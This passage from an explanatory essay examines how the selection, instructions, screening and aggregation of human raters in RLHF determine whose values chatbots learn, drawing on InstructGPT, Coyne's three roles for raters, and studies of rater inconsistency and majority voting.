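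The size of the gap matters because the developer then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards. Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, and they choose the penalty's weight. In theory, the best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the chatbot's earlier odds of giving answer A rather than answer B by exp(gap / weight).

With a weight of 1, a chatbot that initially gave both answers equally often would end up giving A 60 per cent of the time, matching the unscreened raters' preferences. With a weight of 0.2, it would give A 88 per cent of the time. If the developer had also screened the raters, it would give B only about once in 7,800 replies. Real training doesn't reach this ideal balance, but the calculation shows how a view held by 40 per cent of raters can almost disappear from a chatbot's answers.

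### The contractors who trained InstructGPT

OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they chose and instructed the raters. They are unusually frank about whose preferences went into the model, though the paper is too old to show how OpenAI works today.

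OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing platform. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The company tested how well applicants recognised and responded to sensitive material, and checked how often they agreed with its researchers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, reports a "soft" cut-off at 75 per cent agreement, so someone below it could presumably still be hired for other reasons.

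The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, so one person's opinion about one prompt could supply 36 preference labels. To save money, OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons. When two contractors judged the same pair, they agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, so in more than a quarter of cases the label would have depended on which contractor received the task. The contractors' own values could therefore influence the labels, though some of the disagreement was probably carelessness or indifference.

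OpenAI also hired a second group of contractors who had not taken the screening test and whose labels it did not use for training. This group agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time, slightly more than the screened group did. So there is no sign that screening made contractors more alike here, unlike in the marriage example. Screening may still have brought their choices closer to the researchers', which agreement among contractors doesn't measure.

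The instructions had a clearer influence. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, even if a request could be harmful. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

Suppose a user asks for jokes about a colleague's accent, and one answer supplies five good ones while the other politely declines. A contractor who followed the instructions would choose the jokes when labelling training data and the refusal when labelling for evaluation, because the instructions for the two tasks differed. Someone who saw only her labels might think she had become more considerate of the colleague.

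OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. The finished model tended to hedge even when the answer was clear. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from the instruction. The contractors may have followed it without caring much about humility themselves.

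Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors' beliefs and cultural backgrounds may have affected their value judgments. But they also write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Customers also had some influence because they supplied most of the prompts. The waiting list for customers had started with OpenAI employees, which tilted it towards people in their networks. In its summary of the work, OpenAI warned that these influences did not guarantee that the model matched the preferences of any broader group.

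For InstructGPT, then, the client had the most say in how to weigh one value against another. Contractors probably had more influence on prompts that the instructions didn't cover. The marriage question might have been one of these, because both answers are polite, truthful and reasonably helpful.

### Three roles for a rater in Nairobi

Coyne, who works at the University of Toronto, argues that developers rarely make clear why they want raters' judgments. They may want raters to extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may want evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may want to give raters authority, so that the raters' decision counts because of whom they represent. Each role calls for different hiring and different checks:

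| Role | Whom to hire | How to check the labels | How to combine different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to choose as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' labels | Usually keep a single answer |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | See whether raters agree | Usually keep a single answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Don't require agreement with other raters or with the designers | Keep the percentages |
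| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't require agreement with other raters or with the designers | Use a fair procedure, perhaps a majority vote |

Suppose a rater in Nairobi receives the marriage question with the guideline "prefer answers that leave personal decisions to the user". She thinks a marriage concerns both families and that B, the answer about the uncle, is better advice.

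If the rater's role is to extend the designers' judgment, she should choose A, assuming they would choose it too. Coyne writes that designers have no reason to accept a label they consider wrong, since they only wanted a copy of their own opinion. The rater could still help them by asking what the guideline means. They may not have thought the rule through, since B also leaves the decision to the user, who can ignore her uncle's advice.

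If the designers want evidence, they have a reason to take her choice seriously even though they disagree with it, but they need to know what it is evidence of. She may have seen several couples reconcile with their parents after a relative stepped in, which would be evidence about what helps. Or she may think that most people she knows would find A cold, which would be evidence about local opinion. The preference label alone doesn't show which. It also records only one person's view, and a colleague who married against her parents' wishes might well choose A.

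Penalising raters for disagreeing with the guideline would make this evidence less reliable. If a Kenyan rater chooses the answer the guideline favours to protect her score, the designers will think she has confirmed their opinion.

If raters have authority, the developer should act on their decision even if it still thinks they are wrong. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this authority. A rater would have it only as part of a randomly chosen or representative group, and only if the developer had agreed to be bound by the group's decision. The people an outsourcing firm hires for their English and willingness to work for low pay are not such a group. Even a developer that set up a proper panel would still have to decide whom it should represent. A panel of Kenyans might choose B, and a panel of the chatbot's users worldwide might choose A.

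Coyne applies these distinctions to published research and finds that developers have wanted different things. He classes InstructGPT as an extension of the designers' judgment. By contrast, a team at Anthropic wrote in 2022 that, for "helpful" and "harmless", it mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". The team didn't filter workers by agreement, although it banned a few whose work was very poor. Coyne reads this as a request for evidence. The Nairobi rater could have chosen B there with a clear conscience, at least until someone discussed the question in the team's Slack channel for hard cases.

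This is an exception to the pattern at annotation firms, where quality usually meant doing what the client expected. It shows that a developer can run a large project without rewarding raters for matching its opinions. But this was one team's choice in 2022, and the outsourcing firms that now supply raters may add their own checks, as Surge AI's leaked guideline suggests.

Some developers have mixed annotators' roles. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a contractor couldn't tell from this whether to use company policy, her community's standards or her own. Three contractors might each have used a different standard, and OpenAI would have trained the reward model on their labels as if they had all answered the same question.

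He also warns that a company could use raters to shift responsibility. It might claim that a chatbot reflects the public's values after dropping every rater who disagreed with its staff. In the marriage example, the company could truthfully announce that 86 per cent of its raters preferred A.

Coyne recommends collecting labels separately for different kinds of questions. Designers could decide whether a chatbot sounds cheerful, people who know a community could judge what is offensive there, and a representative panel could decide whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. The marriage question would be hard to assign because it involves facts about how families react, customs that differ between communities, and a disagreement about how much adult children owe their parents. Someone would have to decide how much each part counts, and Coyne acknowledges that his three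 roles would apply to that decision too.

### Inconsistent raters, or lenient ones?

In all three roles, a rater's choice is assumed to reflect an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that it always does, and searched two existing datasets for raters who had contradicted themselves. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In the other, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

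Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person scored the same answer from the same chatbot more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. It is hard to imagine a moral view that would explain this. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West was a good role model. That rater may have first thought the reply was admirably balanced and later thought it was evasive.

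The researchers judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot, depending on what came to mind. They attributed four to confusion about the task and only one to a genuine but unsettled view. They had picked these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions can't be used to estimate how often raters in general lack an opinion.

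PluriHarms contained no exact repeats, so it compared seven pairs of similar requests. It treated three pairs as equivalent, and on those a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7 per cent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words. In other cases, the rater could have had a reason to score the requests differently. One gave 93 to a question about how a security researcher would take an app apart to find its weaknesses, but 12 to a similar question from someone studying security testing, perhaps because the rater trusted the student more.

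Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts, though this result comes from PluriHarms alone. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, then compared how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme with how widely they varied in random sets of prompts. They counted raters with a high ratio of the first to the second as inconsistent.

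This measure has a serious weakness. Li and colleagues had deliberately written requests that ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous, so a careful rater should give very different scores within a theme. Suppose two raters score five requests about self-harm, from a question about warning signs to a demand for methods:

| | Scores | Variance within the theme | Variance in random sets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
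| Rater who objects to the whole subject | 90, 90, 95, 95, 100 | 14 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Rater who judges each request separately | 5, 20, 50, 80, 100 | 1,264 | 1,000 | 1.26 |

By this measure, the second rater is far less consistent, although she may be carefully applying a sensible standard. A filter that removed her would drop raters who consider what the user wants to know and keep those who react to the subject.

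The results fit this suspicion, since the raters who counted as more consistent gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent judgments make the overall verdict too permissive. But the filter may have removed lenient raters, including some with a settled view that adults should be able to ask about dangerous things. The researchers acknowledge that filtering can discard real opinions along with noise, and leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

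The figure of 18.6 per cent is also uncertain. The paper's appendix describes drawing five raters at a time and taking the majority verdict. Compared with draws from all the raters, draws from only the more consistent half flipped the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3 per cent), and draws from only the less consistent half flipped it for 11 (7.3 per cent). Together that is 28 requests, or 18.7 per cent, so the published figure may combine the two. If so, removing the less consistent raters flipped about one verdict in nine, not almost one in five.

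Some verdicts would probably flip if a developer removed half the raters at random, because many requests were borderline and five people can easily split three to two. Comparing the result with random halves would show how much of the effect comes from inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues partly address the worry about minorities. Raters' race, sex, politics and religiousness barely predicted whether they counted as inconsistent, so the filter probably wouldn't have removed many more people from one group than another. It could still remove one opinion more often than another, which is enough to widen the gap between two rewards.

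The same dataset can be used to test whether raters' backgrounds influence their judgments when they are free to use their own values. Li and colleagues found that raters who had experienced more abuse online, or who used social media more, tended to rate requests as more harmful. Men, liberals and more educated raters tended to give lower harm scores. The importance of religion to a rater did not on its own predict their scores.

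Raters' traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores, or 7 per cent when the researchers included combinations of traits, while the content of the requests explained 27 per cent. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was bound to come from the requests, since they ranged from harmless to horrible. Even so, the results don't suggest that a rater's background largely determines what she considers harmful. Raters from several countries might have differed more.

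### Majority votes and guessed preferences

A developer can lose minority opinions without removing any raters. If 60 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B, and the developer records only the winner, the reward model is trained on the same label as if all 100 had chosen A. For that pair alone, no finite gap between the model's scores for A and B would fit the data perfectly. In practice, other comparisons and limits on training keep the gap finite, but the record still doesn't show that the raters disagreed.

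Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, argue that majority voting routinely silences minorities in this way. They reviewed 346 papers selected from almost 31,000. The trap in their title is the belief that agreement shows a label is correct. A developer can raise agreement, the usual measure of a dataset's quality, by dropping people who disagree.

An experiment by Gordon and colleagues shows how much the choice of people can matter. In their system, called jury learning, a developer decides what mix of people should judge whether a comment is toxic, and software predicts how such people would vote. Changing the mix altered 14 per cent of the verdicts. If a system reports which jury it used, users can at least see that somebody chose it.

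Munir and colleagues also describe "performative alignment", in which workers who fear losing pay suppress their own view and guess what the client wants. This makes disagreement hard to preserve, because keeping every rater's answer, and not only the majority's, won't recover the Nairobi rater's opinion if she chose A to protect her score.

They recommend discussion instead of voting. One study they cite found that annotators in conflict zones disagreed on up to 71 per cent of hate speech, and they believe only deliberation among local experts could settle such cases. Discussion can clear up a misunderstood slang word, but regular meetings did not end the arguments among Sama's Ethiopian moderators.

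The review is a better guide to academic criticism of annotation than to what leading AI companies do. More than half of its papers came from two conferences on how people use computers, and only 18 came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which are mostly used by researchers who already doubt that labels can be neutral. This selection doesn't affect the point about majority voting, which follows from arithmetic.

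### When a model compares the answers

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the answers in place of a human rater, and developers train the chatbot on the model's choices. Coyne calls this a major new trend and says it is much cheaper than hiring people and has performed about as well in early studies. He doesn't estimate how much of developers' feedback now comes from models. Ghafouri and colleagues still describe human preferences as central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

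In constitutional AI, people write principles and a model applies them. Coyne thinks that specific principles carry their writers' preferences more directly than a vague instruction to raters to avoid harm. But the model has to interpret the principles using what it learned from its training text. If a principle says "respect the user's independence", the model has to decide whether mentioning her uncle is disrespectful. Its decision may reflect how people on the internet usually write about marriage, which may differ from what the designers or a rater in Nairobi think.

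People still choose the principles and may check the results. Munir and colleagues describe a broader shift in annotation, from producing labels to verifying a model's labels. Verifiers tend to accept a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. When there are millions of labels, they can check only a small sample.

Suppose the Nairobi rater now sees the marriage question with A already marked as the better answer. She might have chosen B if she had compared the two answers herself, but A isn't absurd and she has 200 more labels to check before lunch, so she clicks "approve". The company can say that a person reviewed the label, but her approval records very little of her judgment.

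Developers often test a model's judgments by comparing them with people's, and earlier decisions about which raters to keep can affect the result. In the marriage example, a model that always prefers A would agree with 60 per cent of the original 100 raters, but with 86 per cent of those who remained after screening. The developer might take the higher figure as proof that the model understands human preferences and stop hiring raters, even though the model had only learned to agree with the raters the developer kept.

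Ghafouri and colleagues add that a model could match answers that never reflected an opinion. If raters scored greetings almost at random, a model's close agreement with their scores would not be a sign of quality.

### Asking people by country and community

Developers could instead ask people from particular countries or communities what they prefer. Coyne notes that few datasets are suitably diverse or representative, partly because such data are expensive to collect. PRISM is one attempt to collect representative and multicultural feedback on chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues were able to test almost 1,400 of its raters for consistency. D3CODE is larger, but its participants rated comments, not chatbots' answers.

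Developers may also struggle to reach a cross-section of a country. Munir and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while many annotation tools work properly only on a computer. A developer studying Kenyans' views on marriage could easily end up with answers from Kenyans who own laptops, and they may be younger, richer and more willing to defy their parents than most Kenyans.

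Coyne distinguishes a representative group, which matches the population's make-up, from a diverse one, which includes a wide range of people whatever their share of the population. A representative group may do little for a small community. Suppose a community makes up 5 per cent of a chatbot's users and everyone in it prefers B, the answer about the uncle, while the other users prefer A by 60 to 40. In a representative group of 100, A would win by 57 to 43. Including the community would shrink the gap in reward from about 0.41 to 0.28, but a chatbot trained to earn the highest reward would still favour A for everyone, including members of that community.

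A developer could give the community's answers more weight. Ouyang and colleagues suggested this in 2022 for text that disproportionately affects a minority. Coyne describes a later method that gives priority to whichever groups the model serves worst. In the marriage example, each of the community's five raters would need to count about four times as much as any other rater to tie the vote. The developer would also have to decide which groups qualify, and people inside a group may disagree as much as people outside it. For example, a daughter who wants to marry against her parents' wishes may not want a chatbot to give extra weight to her community's view of marriage.

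Ouyang and colleagues considered making separate versions of a chatbot for different groups, which would avoid forcing one answer on everybody, but pointed out that someone would still have to choose whose preferences each version followed. A Kenyan version might recommend the uncle where an American version might not, and a Kenyan student in Ohio could choose between them only if the company let her.

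Another approach is to have outsiders write the principles. In collective constitutional AI, a group chosen to be representative writes them, and a model then applies them to individual answers. This gives the public a say without anyone having to rate thousands of replies. But people who agree on a principle can disagree about what it requires. Most of the 100 raters in the marriage example might endorse "respect both the user's freedom and her family", and the model would still have to choose between A and B.
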